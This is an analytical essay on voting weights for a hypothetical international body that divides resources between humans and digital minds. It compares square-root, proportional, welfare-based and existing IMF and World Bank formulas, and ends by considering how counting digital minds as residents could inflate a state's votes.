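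Governments often prefer a high threshold, for reasons that have little to do with citizens' influence. A union of states may not want to overturn its arrangements too easily, and Machover thinks two-thirds would be quite reasonable for especially important matters. Governments also care much more about blocking proposals than about helping to pass them, although a vote can be decisive either way. Raising the threshold is the only way to give each government more blocking power while keeping the shares of power in line with the square root. In 2007, the four largest members wanted to be able to block decisions together, and because they would have had about 33.7% of square-root votes, the threshold had to be about 67%.

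No threshold satisfies all of these criteria. At 51% the Council would pass many laws that reflect the majority's will, but the largest states would be easy to outvote. At 67% those states would be protected, and the Council would pass fewer laws. Machover regards the choice as political, but thinks politicians should make it knowing the consequences.

In Leech and Machover's results for 27 states, the weights that give each state voting power proportional to the square root of its population hardly change between thresholds of 51% and about 70%, but change quickly above that. A body could therefore use simple square-root weights, set the threshold anywhere from 55% to 69%, and still give citizens nearly equal influence. Machover concludes that supporters of the square-root rule should argue for the weights and let governments bargain over the threshold.

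A world body would have less room to bargain, because if its 193 members voted by coin toss, the share of votes in favor would stay much closer to half. With square-root weights based on 2005 populations, a bell-curve estimate suggests that about one proposal in 700 would reach two-thirds under coin-toss voting, compared with about one in 13 in the EU of 27. China would have roughly half as much power per vote as the smallest states, so its citizens would again have less influence than the citizens of those states.

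Having many members doesn't solve this problem. Penrose expected that in a large body, power would come to match weight without any adjustment. Lindner and Machover found a counterexample in 2004, but conjectured that the claim almost always holds. Chang, Chua and Machover tested this conjecture by simulation in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) and, for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, confirmed it at a threshold of 50% but not at other values. If the founders of an allocation body wanted both a two-thirds threshold and equal influence for citizens, they would have to give the largest countries more votes than the square root does, and explain the adjustment to the public.

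The argument from stability is also weaker for an allocation body than for the EU. When the Council fails to pass a law, the existing law usually stays in force. New resources in space might have no existing division to preserve, so a high threshold would mostly protect whoever reached them first.

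## When citizens of one country think alike

Penrose's rule assumes that citizens vote independently of one another, like coin tosses. A million such votes would almost always split close to evenly, so the country's delegate would represent a majority only slightly larger than the minority. But citizens of the same country follow the same news, pay the same taxes and argue with one another at work, so their votes usually don't split that evenly.

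Suppose one country has a million voters and another has a hundred million. If every voter decides by coin toss, the average margins are about 800 and 8,000 votes, so Penrose's rule gives the large country ten times the weight. If compatriots instead tend to agree, so that a typical question divides each country 60 to 40 one way or the other, the margins become 200,000 and 20 million votes, and the fair ratio of weights rises to 100 to 1, the same as the ratio of populations. The ratio would still be 100 to 1 if both countries were nearly unanimous.

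Even slight agreement among a country's citizens makes the fair voting weights nearly proportional to population. Suppose a shared mood in each country gives every citizen the same chance of voting yes, and that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 49.5% and 50.5%. The average margin is then about 5,000 votes in the small country and 500,000 in the large one, so the fair ratio of their weights is about 99 to 1.

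The chance of casting a decisive vote changes in the same way. If results in both countries typically fall between 40% and 60%, the large country has a hundred times as many possible vote totals in that range, so an exact tie there is about a hundred times less likely, rather than ten times.

### How close real elections are

Coin tossing implies that percentage margins shrink as electorates grow. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, using state results from US presidential elections between 1960 and 2000, elections to state legislatures, the Senate and the House of Representatives (with House data going back to 1896), and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. For each group of elections, they fitted a curve proportional to n^α to the percentage margin between the two leading parties, where n is the number of voters. Coin tossing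 predicts an α of −0.5, while an α of zero would mean that the size of the electorate makes no difference to closeness.

The presidential results gave an α of −0.16. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the number of voters cuts the typical percentage margin roughly in half, whereas it would fall to a tenth if voters tossed coins. In every other group α was also closer to zero than to −0.5, and the results as a whole were roughly consistent with −0.1.

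Gelman and colleagues attribute this to swings in opinion. A recession or a scandal moves millions of voters in the same direction, and adding more voters doesn't average out the shift. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its results would vary about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but they vary more than that.

To test the explanation, the researchers took the presidential vote in all 435 congressional districts, shifted each year's results so that the national average was 50%, and randomly assigned the districts to imaginary states. This removed national, regional and state swings but kept the real districts. The fitted α became −0.494, almost exactly Penrose's value, so his rule would work well in a country without such swings.

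If margins shrink as n^−0.1, fair weights grow as n^0.9. A country with a hundred times the population of another would then get 63 times as many votes, instead of the ten times it would get under a square-root rule. Gelman and colleagues hesitated to recommend the 0.9 exponent because weights proportional to population give similar results, are easier to explain and are "basically fair".

Most of these elections took place in the United States, and all were contests between parties, which may divide people differently from a question about sharing resources. American states also share nationwide swings, while the usual theory of two-tier voting assumes that opinions in different member states are unrelated. Even so, the pattern held in very different kinds of elections, and nobody has produced comparable evidence for the square root rule.

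### Should a constitution ignore opinion?

Defenders of the square root reply that a constitution shouldn't depend on how people happen to vote. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argued that every voter has the right to choose either side, so designers should count every possible combination of votes equally. On this view, the coin-toss assumption reflects voters' rights and doesn't predict their behavior.

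Gelman and colleagues agree that weights should ignore temporary loyalties. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes to compensate for its predictable presidential results. But treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every citizen the same chance of voting yes and the same tendency to agree with compatriots, without specifying which country leans which way. Such models yield square-root weights, proportional weights or anything between, depending on how strong that tendency is.

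The mathematician Werner Kirsch, who developed several of these models, still prefers the square root for constitutions. In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, he points out that constitutions should last a long time, while patterns of agreement can change within a few years. He thinks people in modern societies, at least in the West, are becoming more independent as churches, parties and unions lose influence. He also considers it more important to protect small countries from large ones than the reverse.

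His last reason is a value judgment, and a body could adopt it openly without modeling votes as coin tosses. The first two are weaker. Which way a country leans may change every few years, but Gelman and colleagues found, in data covering most of a century, that votes in large electorates were much less close than coin tosses would produce. A founder who knew nothing about any particular country would still have good reason to expect its citizens to agree more often than coin tosses would.

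### From independent voters to blocs

In Kirsch's analysis, a country's fair weight is the average margin in its own popular vote. This weight minimizes the average squared difference between the margin in the common body and the margin in a popular vote of everyone. The result holds no matter how strongly people within a country agree, as long as opinions in different countries are independent.

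One of his models has a "common belief" that pulls a whole country towards yes or no. The pull might come from a strong church, on abortion but not on speed limits, or from one person who controls most of the media. If the typical strength of the pull is the same in large and small countries, fair weights are proportional to population. If larger countries are more diverse and the pull weakens as population grows, fair weights can be proportional to population raised to any power between one half and one.

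In another model, which Kirsch borrowed from the physics of magnets, people tend to side with the majority around them, and a number J measures the strength of this tendency. Below J = 1, the fair weight still grows with the square root of population. Above J = 1, it is proportional to population. The change at J = 1 is abrupt. In a country of one million, the average margin is about 2,500 votes at J = 0.9 and about 500,000 at J = 1.1, when a typical vote splits 75 to 25. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) used models of this kind to calculate the democracy deficit, their term for how far the common body's vote departs from the popular vote on average.

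Two arguments for the square root give the same result when citizens vote as if tossing coins, but not when they tend to agree. One is based on the chance of casting a decisive vote and the other on the average margin. Grimmett (2018), in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, compares the chance that a citizen's vote decides the outcome with what he calls *conditional influence*, which is how much more likely a proposal is to pass when that citizen votes yes than when she votes no. Conditional influence can be large even if her vote changes nothing, because her yes is evidence that her compatriots are voting yes too. Multiplying it by the number of voters gives the average margin.

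The table applies his three cases to a country of 1,001 voters. The last two columns show how a state's fair power would grow with its population N under each argument.

| How citizens vote | Chance that one vote decides | Conditional influence | Fair power, by decisive votes | Fair power, by average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 2.5% | 2.5% | √N | √N |
| Shared chance of yes, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% | 0.1% | about 50% | N | N |
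| Shared chance of yes, always one-third or two-thirds | less than 1 in 10^27 | about 33% | exponential | N |

In the last case, giving every citizen an equal chance of casting a decisive vote would require weights that grow exponentially with population, which is absurd. Weights based on the average margin are still sensible, so it is the better guide when people agree. But the margin measures how well a delegate represents the people at home, and a citizen who is usually on the winning side because her neighbors agree with her gains no power from their agreement.

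Grimmett also calculated exact voting power under the Jagiellonian Compromise for the EU's 27 members, and confirmed that each state's power almost exactly matches its votes at the recommended threshold. At a simple majority, Germany had 4.5% more power than its votes implied, and no state had more than 2.4% less. Total power was about 60% higher than at the recommended threshold. Like Machover, Grimmett would leave the choice of threshold to politicians. These calculations assume that governments vote at random, so they don't test whether citizens vote independently. He calls the assumptions behind the Compromise "arguably fragile and unrealistic", but offers no better set of weights.

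### Choosing weights to maximize welfare

Instead of equalizing influence, a designer could choose the weights that leave people best off in total. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) does this for yes-or-no decisions. If 62% of a country's people favor a proposal and 38% oppose it, their delegate votes yes, and passing the proposal benefits a net 24% of the population. The best weight for a country is the average size of this surplus, which is the same average margin that Kirsch derived in a different way.

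They illustrate it with three countries that have one, one and three citizens. Each citizen tosses a coin to choose a side, then gains one point if the decision goes their way and loses one if it doesn't. With votes proportional to population and a simple majority, the country of three decides everything, and the average total is 1.5 points. The majority in that country outnumbers the minority by only 1.5 people on average, because its citizens usually split two to one. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 let any two countries decide, which raises the average total to 1.75.

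Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks, such as farmers, union members or intellectuals. They assume that people in the same block always agree and that different blocks form their opinions independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and when there are many blocks, the best weight grows with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and the best weight is proportional to population.

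If people think alike in blocks of one million, Germany has 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, and France has 59 blocks and a weight of 6.2. These weights explain 96% of the variation in the votes that EU governments negotiated at Nice, while population alone explains 81%. The closer fit shows that the negotiators' compromise resembled these weights, but it doesn't show that the theory behind them is true. Barberà and Jackson think that Malta must have more than one block but fewer than Germany, so the best weights probably lie between these and weights proportional to population.

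The threshold is separate in their model and depends on how much people lose from an unwanted change compared with what they gain from a wanted one. If the loss and gain are equal, a simple majority is best. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold should be two-thirds. The 73.9% threshold set at Nice would suit people whose loss is nearly three times their gain.

The rule that maximizes total welfare doesn't treat citizens equally. Suppose two countries have one block each and a third has five. The rule then lets any two countries decide, so a citizen of a small country gets her way 75% of the time and a citizen of the large one 59%. If the third country grows to seven blocks, the rule lets it decide alone. Its citizens then get their way 66% of the time, and those of the small countries 50%, the same as chance.

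Koriyama and colleagues (2013) changed this result, as Grimmett mentions, by introducing a concave utility function, which means that getting your way once more matters less if you already get it often. Moving some weight from large countries to small ones can then raise total welfare even when compatriots agree strongly, because the citizens of small countries would otherwise lose most often. For an allocation body, this is a better argument for compressed weights than coin tossing is, since it depends on how much people mind losing rather than on whether they think alike.

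### Decisions on a scale

The human–digital split is a number between 0 and 100%, so a body could bargain over it instead of voting yes or no on one proposal. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) models decisions of this kind. In the model, each delegate takes the position of the median citizen at home, and the body adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions, which is the only position that no alternative can beat by a simple majority.

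If all citizens form their opinions independently, square-root weights again give them equal influence, but for a different reason. The median opinion in a larger country varies less, so its delegate is more often near the center, where the deciding position usually lies. With equal weights, a country four times the size of another is twice as likely to hold the deciding position. Doubling its weight makes it four times as likely, in proportion to its population.

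This advantage disappears when citizens of the same country share opinions. Kurz and colleagues model each person's position as an individual view plus a component shared by everyone in the country. The table compares a country of one hundred million people with a country of one million in a body with many members, using their formula for bell-curve opinions.

| Spread of the shared component, relative to individual views | Fair weight of the larger country, relative to the smaller |
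|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 0.01% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 63 |
| 1% | 99 |

The ratio is far from both extremes only when the shared component is very small. If national opinions vary even 1% as much as individual ones, proportional weights are almost exact.

Kurz and colleagues warn against using proportional weights in very small bodies. If one of two members has twenty times the other's population, proportional weights make it a dictator, and it is debatable whether that is fairer than equal weights. Maaser and Napel (2009) found in an early draft that the square-root result holds only for a simple majority, whereas a linear rule also works at higher thresholds if compatriots share opinions. In simulations reported in *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter*, the square-root rule maximizes total welfare if citizens are independent, and the linear rule does so if compatriots are similar enough and don't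 mind risk.

All of these models assume that one country's opinions are independent of another's. If people of similar religion, age or income tend to agree across borders, each delegate's vote carries information about people in other countries, and Barberà and Jackson note that the best rule may then be too complicated to express as a list of weights. People's views on digital minds might well follow this pattern.

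### Delegates who don't follow a majority

Every formula that gives votes to states relies on some link between how a government votes and what its people want. Kirsch assumes that each government knows what most of its citizens want and votes accordingly, which he admits may be "a little naive". Elections decide who governs, but a minister may vote three years later on a question that no party mentioned in its campaign. Kurz and colleagues cite evidence that legislators' positions can be far from their median voter's when opinion in their districts is divided.

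The average-margin approach can allow for delegates who don't always follow the majority at home. If a delegate sides with that majority 75% of the time and against it 25%, regardless of the margin, the average surplus is half of what a perfectly faithful delegate would have. Under proportional weights, a country of 100 million with such a delegate should have the same weight as a faithfully represented country of 50 million. A delegate whose vote is unrelated to what the people want should have no weight.

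Barberà and Jackson mention a large country ruled by a dictator whose vote is uncorrelated with his people's preferences. Their model gives it less weight than a smaller country with a responsive delegate. But because they measure the benefit to citizens, a dictator could still deserve some weight if his interests coincided with theirs. He would probably want humanity to get a large share, as most of his people would. He would also want his state to get much of that share, but his people would benefit from that only if he passed it on.

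The claim that Penrose's rule gives citizens equal influence is harder to defend. A citizen of a country without free elections has practically no chance of swaying the vote at home, and no voting weight can make up for that. Giving her country more votes gives its rulers more power and leaves less for citizens elsewhere. The rule can therefore equalize influence only among people who live in democracies.

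The argument that population weights protect people who can't vote is weaker for dictatorships than for democracies, because a dictator's subjects can't remove him. Gelman and colleagues accept a similar argument within democracies, where children and non-citizens count towards a state's population and the voters, who can remove a government that neglects the children, represent everyone who lives there.

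Reducing the weight of undemocratic states would follow from Barberà and Jackson's reasoning, but somebody would have to judge every government, and those judged harshly could refuse to join. Measuring agreement from official election results would be worse. If a government rigs an election with 100 million voters and reports 95% support, the margin is 90 million. In a free country of the same size that splits 52 to 48, the margin is 4 million, so the country with the rigged election would get more than 22 times the weight.

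The simplest safeguard is to assume that citizens agree to the same degree in every country. Based on evidence from real elections, this means weights roughly proportional to population. A drawback is that China's government, which doesn't hold competitive national elections, would have about a hundred times the votes of a democracy with 14 million people, compared with ten times under the square-root rule.

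## The same countries and coalitions under each formula

If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together cast about 35% of them. The existing and proposed formulas give the two countries from 1% to 20%. The table compares them with four other countries. All figures are percentages.

| Country | Share of world population | One state, one vote | IMF | World Bank | Square-root rule (arithmetic) | Schwartzberg's formula |
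|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.79 | 0.52 | 2.63 | 2.95 | 4.62 | 7.94 |
| China | 17.02 | 0.52 | 6.08 | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.99 |
| United States | 4.20 | 0.52 | 16.49 | 15.98 | 2.24 | 8.28 |
| Nigeria | 2.92 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| Germany | 1.01 | 0.52 | 5.31 | 4.09 | 1.10 | 1.87 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The populations are Worldometer's estimates for 2026. The IMF column comes from Petróczy's *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which lists the votes of all 191 members. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* gives the votes in its main lending arm on April 16, 2026. The last column uses the GDP version of Schwartzberg's formula, from *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*. The data in that column are from 2017, so it slightly understates the voting shares of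 fast-growing countries such as Nigeria.

Nigeria's row works like this:

- Population: Nigeria has 242.4 million people. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8,300.7 million for the world in July 2026, and 242.4 / 8,300.7 is 2.92%.
- One state, one vote: 1 / 193 is 0.52%.
- IMF: 25,997 votes out of 5,041,052 is 0.52%.
- World Bank: 20,274 votes out of 2,918,202 is 0.69%.
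- Square-root rule: the square root of Nigeria's population is 15,570, and the square roots for all 193 UN members add up to about 832,500. The first divided by the second is 1.87%.
- Schwartzberg's formula: the average of Nigeria's shares of population, GDP and membership is (2.549 + 0.683 + 0.518) / 3, or 1.25%.

Nigeria is the sixth most populous country, but it gets almost exactly the same share of votes at the IMF as it would if every state had one vote. The IMF's weights help only countries with large economies.

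Each country would favor the formula that gives it the most votes. The United States and Germany do best at the IMF, India and China under Schwartzberg's formula, Nigeria under the square-root rule, and Tuvalu with equal votes. India, China and Nigeria get a smaller share of the votes than of the population under all five formulas. Under the square-root rule, countries with fewer than about 99 million people (arithmetic), like Germany, get a larger share of the votes than of the population, and larger countries get a smaller one.

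The gap in voting weight between individual citizens also varies widely by formula. An American has about 27 times the voting weight of an Indian at the IMF, 23 times at the World Bank, 4.3 times under Schwartzberg's formula, 4.2 times with one vote per country and twice under the square-root rule (all ratios are calculated). Schwartzberg's formula gives both countries far more votes than they have in the General Assembly, but it leaves an Indian no better off relative to an American.

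### Four coalitions

Governments rarely vote alone, so the same comparison is more useful for groups. The Group of Seven (G7) consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada. All the figures are percentages calculated from the same data.

| Coalition | Share of world population | One state, one vote | IMF | World Bank | Square-root rule | Schwartzberg's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
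| India and China | 34.8 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 19.9 |
| The 54 African states | 19.1 | 28.0 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 28.8 | 16.2 |
| G7 | 9.5 | 3.6 | 41.2 | 39.5 | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| The 65 least populous UN members | 0.9 | 33.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 12 |

Africa has only slightly more people than India, 1.58 billion against 1.48 billion, but it has more than six times as many votes under the square-root rule. A population gets more votes under this rule when it is divided among many states. If people in the same country tend to agree with one another, much of Africa's advantage comes from its division into 54 states.

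India, China and all of Africa together have 54% of the world's people. At the IMF they have 15.2% of the votes, just enough to block a decision that needs 85%. The United States, with 4% of the world's people, can also block such a decision. The coalition would have only about 9,000 votes to spare, so if any one of Nigeria, Egypt or South Africa voted the other way, the remaining 55 governments could no longer block it. At the World Bank the coalition has 16.1% of the votes, almost the same share as the United States.

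### The smallest share of humanity that can decide

A more systematic way to compare the formulas is to calculate the smallest share of humanity that a winning coalition could represent. One ranks the states by votes per inhabitant, then adds them from the top until their combined votes reach the threshold for passing a decision. The smallest share that can block a decision is found the same way, except that the coalition needs only enough votes to keep the other states below the threshold.

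A coalition needs just over 15% of the votes, or 756,158, to block a quota change at the IMF. If countries are added in order of votes per inhabitant, Tuvalu comes first, with one vote for every six people. Twenty-two other very small countries come next, followed by rich, mid-sized ones such as Norway, Singapore and the Netherlands, with a few more tiny states among them. About fifty countries are enough to reach the total, and together they have 164 million people, or 2% of the world's population.

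Because states can't be divided, the last one to join usually adds more votes than the coalition needs, and replacing it with smaller states brings the total closer to the number required. The figures for equal votes are exact for these populations, but the other results are estimates that might be a few tenths of a percentage point too high. The last column shows the smallest number of governments that could block a decision, usually the members with the most votes.

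| Formula | Threshold | Smallest share of humanity that can pass (arithmetic) | Smallest share of humanity that can block (arithmetic) | Fewest governments that can block (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Two-thirds, or 129 of 193 states | 8.8% | 0.9% | 65 |
| IMF, ordinary decisions | More than 50% of votes | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| IMF, quota changes | 85% of votes | 34% | 2% | 1 |
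| World Bank, treaty amendments | 85% of votes | 35% | 1.8% | 1 |
| World double majority | 107 of 193 states and 65% of population | 65% | 2.4% | 4 |
| Square-root rule | 55.5% of votes | 23% | 16% | 30 |
| Schwartzberg's formula | More than 50% of votes | 21% | 21% | 19 |

The square-root threshold is where states' voting power should most closely match their votes. With 2026 populations, the formula from Życzkowski and Słomczyński gives ½ × (1 + 90,852 / 832,507), or 55.5%, where 90,852 is the square root of the 193 members' total population.

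Raising the IMF's threshold from 50% to 85% of votes more than triples the minimum share of humanity needed to pass a decision, but cuts the minimum share needed to block one to a fifth of what it was. Even at 85%, governments representing about 5.4 billion people could vote against a quota change and lose, because together they have less than 15% of the votes. These include the governments of India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh.

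The fifty countries in the IMF example are unlikely to form an alliance. A blocking coalition of Japan, Germany and France is easier to imagine, and it would represent 3.3% of humanity. Under the square-root rule, the blocking coalition with the fewest people would consist of about 150 states, each with fewer people than Poland or Uzbekistan. Thirty of the largest states could also block, but they have about three-quarters of the world's people. A small minority of humanity could therefore block a decision under either formula, but it would need far more governments to agree under the square-root rule.

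### The same threshold for every formula

Some of these differences come from the thresholds, not the weights. The next table applies a two-thirds threshold to every formula and, for comparison, adds a formula that allocates votes in proportion to population.

| Formula, with a two-thirds threshold | Smallest share of humanity that can pass (arithmetic) | Smallest share of humanity that can block (arithmetic) |
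|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| IMF | 15% | 6% |
| World Bank | 16% | 6% |
| Square-root rule | 32% | 10% |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 40% | 10% |
| Votes in proportion to population | 67% | 33% |

Equal votes do worst on both measures. The IMF's weights do better because many of the votes belong to countries that are fairly populous as well as rich, even though critics usually attack the IMF for ignoring most of the world's people. Schwartzberg's formula requires broader support to pass a decision than the square-root rule does, mainly because it gives India and China together 20% of the votes instead of 9%. The two formulas are about equal on blocking. Under Schwartzberg's formula, the blocking coalition with the fewest people includes the United States and Canada, which have many votes per person because of their GDP.

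Schwartzberg would also require binding decisions to have the support of countries with a majority of the world's population. This would raise the smallest share of the population that can pass a binding decision from 40% to just over 50%, while the smallest share that can block one would stay at 10%. It would give the most populous states more influence, since only seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) make up a majority of humanity.

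### A double majority for the world

The EU formula requires the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. With the 193 members of the United Nations, the threshold would be 107 states, because 55% of 193 is 106.15. The members have 8,254 million people, so the states in favor would need to represent 5,365 million.

This rule requires broader support than any other formula compared above except votes in proportion to population with a two-thirds threshold. States with at least 65% of the members' population must vote yes, whereas a coalition representing a third of humanity can change quotas at the IMF. But the rule is nearly as easy to obstruct as equal votes. Any 87 states can block a proposal, because the remaining 106 are too few to pass it. The 87 least populous states, from Tuvalu up to Paraguay, have 202 million people, fewer than Brazil.

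India and China could together block any proposal on population alone, but only narrowly. Their combined population is 2,889.5 million, which leaves the other 191 members with 5,364.5 million, about 610,000 short of the requirement, or roughly the population of Luxembourg. If the EU's rule that at least four states must oppose a proposal to block it also applied, India and China would need two more governments, which could be as small as Nauru and Tuvalu.

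This margin is too small to rely on. It is well within the uncertainty of the population estimates and depends on whom each government counts. Worldometer lists Hong Kong and Macao separately from mainland China. Adding their 8.1 million people to China's total would raise the margin to about 6 million (arithmetic). India's population is growing and China's is shrinking, and their combined population is growing more slowly than the rest of the world's. If populations keep changing at their current rates, India and China will be about 14 million short of a blocking minority next year (arithmetic).

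A world body could avoid such accidents by setting the population threshold further from the combined share of its two largest members. At 60%, India and China would need partners with another 412 million people to block a decision, for example Indonesia and Nigeria. At 70%, they could comfortably block one by themselves, unless the four-state rule applied. Neither change would affect the 87 small states, which can block through the condition on the number of states.

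### Why the American veto hardly shows in voting power

Petróczy calculated how voting power among the IMF's 191 members changes with the majority required. Under a simple majority, the United States has 23.26% of all voting power, well above its share of the votes, while the other large members have slightly less than theirs. When 85% of the votes are required, the US share of power falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's.

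When decisions need 85% of the votes, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives Germany about as much voting power as the United States, even though the United States can defeat a proposal that all the other members support and Germany can't. The measure assumes that members vote by coin toss, so a proposal almost never gets 85% of the votes. When one does, nearly all the big members must have voted yes, and losing any one of them would usually defeat it. Germany's vote is therefore decisive about as rarely as America's. The American veto shows up in the size of the smallest blocking coalition but not in the share of voting power.

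According to Petróczy, voting power at the IMF most closely matches votes with a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on how one measures the mismatch. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power, close to its share of votes, but would lose its veto. About a quarter of all possible coalitions could pass a proposal. Changing the threshold requires an amendment that the United States can block, so the calculation is mostly useful to people designing a new institution.

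The American veto at the World Bank has a thinner margin. The United States held 16.05% of the votes on April 1, 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States*, and 15.98% two weeks later, presumably because other members had paid for new shares. If other members bought roughly 190,000 more shares and the United States bought none, its share of the votes would drop below 15% and it would lose the veto (own calculation). The largest issue that Bank staff simulated in the latest review was 250,000 shares. In IDA, the World Bank Group's fund for the poorest countries, the United States has only 9.56% of the votes.

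### Alliances, pressure and consensus

These calculations show what the rules allow if any group of governments can act together, but some groups are much more likely to do so than others. The 27 EU members have 25.5% of the votes at the IMF (arithmetic), more than the United States, and their finance ministers already meet regularly. By contrast, the fifty countries in the cheapest blocking coalition have little in common.

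Petróczy reviews attempts to account for this. Dennis Leech and Robert Leech calculated in 2005 that merging the EU's votes into a single bloc would reduce American voting power and increase that of smaller countries. Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues dropped the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely and gave more weight to those between countries with regional or political ties. With an 85% threshold, they found that the group of countries represented by the Netherlands on the IMF's Executive Board had more power than the United States. Both results depend on assumptions about which countries cooperate, and those would be even harder to guess for an allocation body that had never met.

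The figures for the IMF and World Bank also describe votes by all member governments, which seldom meet. The IMF's governors normally meet once a year and can delegate most of their powers to the Executive Board, according to the IMF. Most developing countries share a director on the board with many others, and Petróczy cites research by Ngaire Woods and Domenico Lombardi that found this limits their voice and accountability. A country with 0.52% of the votes may have less influence than that if its director has to balance the views of twenty governments. The IMF also adjusts members' votes on some matters according to their use of its resources, so the official shares vary between decisions.

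Pressure also matters, and its effect depends on how many governments a coalition needs. To block an IMF decision, India, China and the African states would have to keep nearly all 56 of their governments together, and a rich country could try to win one over with aid, trade or debt relief. A bloc with as many votes as one large country is therefore usually weaker, because the large country can block without partners. A bloc that is already united on other matters, as the EU's members often are, may come close. The number of governments needed also matters for passing decisions, because a government that needs 129 votes must persuade many others but can do without any particular one.

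Many international bodies look for consensus before they vote. If an allocation body required consensus, all the formulas would formally give the same result. Any government could object, so Tuvalu, with 9,362 people, would have as much formal power to stop a decision as India, with 1.48 billion. But Tuvalu would probably find it much harder than India to keep objecting after the other 192 governments had agreed.

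## What happens to each formula when digital minds are counted

If an allocation body counted digital minds as residents, a government with enough computers could multiply its population within hours to win a vote. Governments can't do this by raising more human citizens, because people take about twenty years to grow up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that digital beings with moral standing should have political representation. But they warn that the most obvious rule, "one AI instance, one vote", would give most of the power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds became a huge majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control transfer payments and the system of property rights, which would let them decide what humans own.

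Copies that can merge would be even harder to count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person without being conscious, if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. They point out that "one person, one vote" works for humans because each citizen remains a single individual in one body. They see no clear answer to how many persons a system contains if it can copy itself at will and merge with its copies.

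Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, uses the term "fission-fusion monster" for a being that can divide into, say, a thousand individuals and later recombine into one that remembers everything they did. If each copy has a vote, the monster can divide just before an election and merge afterwards. A government could similarly inflate its population count by having such beings divide for census day.

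Digital residents would add to a state's weight in the allocation body whether or not they could vote at home. If they could vote, they might outnumber the human voters and choose the government that sends the delegate. If they couldn't, the humans in charge would gain votes from residents who had no say. The original United States Constitution had this effect because it counted three-fifths of the enslaved population towards a state's seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholders more power over the people they enslaved.

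### How many digital minds there could be

The most detailed estimates are in Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). He counts AI systems that look like minds because they have several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He doesn't try to predict which systems will be conscious.

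Shiller estimates the number of digital minds from both demand and supply. The demand estimate uses guesses about how many customers virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, simulated people and other products will attract, and how soon. The supply estimate takes a projection of the world's stock of AI chips, assumes that a small fraction of their capacity runs digital minds, and divides that fraction by the computing power one mind needs.

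| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The high demand figures are the sum of the 97.5th percentile estimates for every use, which assumes that every use turns out to be extremely popular. The supply figures depend heavily on how much computing power a mind needs. The table assumes 1.4 trillion operations per second, based on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. If a mind needed as much as a human brain, which Shiller puts at a thousand trillion, the moderate supply figure for 2050 would drop from 2.3 billion to about 3 million.

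Census takers would also have to decide what counts as one mind. Shiller counts the roles that users see, so one model that acts as a different friend to each of a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. A government that wanted more votes would use this method because it gives a higher count.

His estimates assume that people build digital minds for companionship, work or entertainment, and he expects demand to limit their number before the supply of chips does. A voting formula based on population would give governments another reason to build them. By his figures, running ten billion small minds continuously would take about as much computing power as all the AI chips produced in 2025 could supply. If each ran for only six hours a week, his guess for a virtual friend, about 4% of those chips would be enough (6 of 168 hours).

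Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, using a stricter definition that requires subjective experience. The median estimates of the probability that such minds would exist were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad also asked how fast the population would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were five years for digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans, and ten years to match that of a trillion.

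These answers measure how much digital minds could benefit or suffer in total, so one very large mind could account for many humans. The answers also vary enormously. Among respondents who didn't answer "never", the average time to match a billion humans was 89 years. Caviola and Saad caution that people who consider digital minds important were probably more likely to take part. Still, respondents gave a reason to expect fast growth under any definition. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever can train the first digital mind can probably run thousands or millions of copies soon afterwards.

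### Ten billion new residents

Suppose a United Nations member with 25 million people registers ten billion digital residents. Its official population rises to 10.025 billion, 401 times what it was. If votes were proportional to population, its weight would also be 401 times as large. Under the square-root rule, its weight would be about 20 times as large, since 20 is roughly the square root of 401. With one vote per state, its weight wouldn't change.

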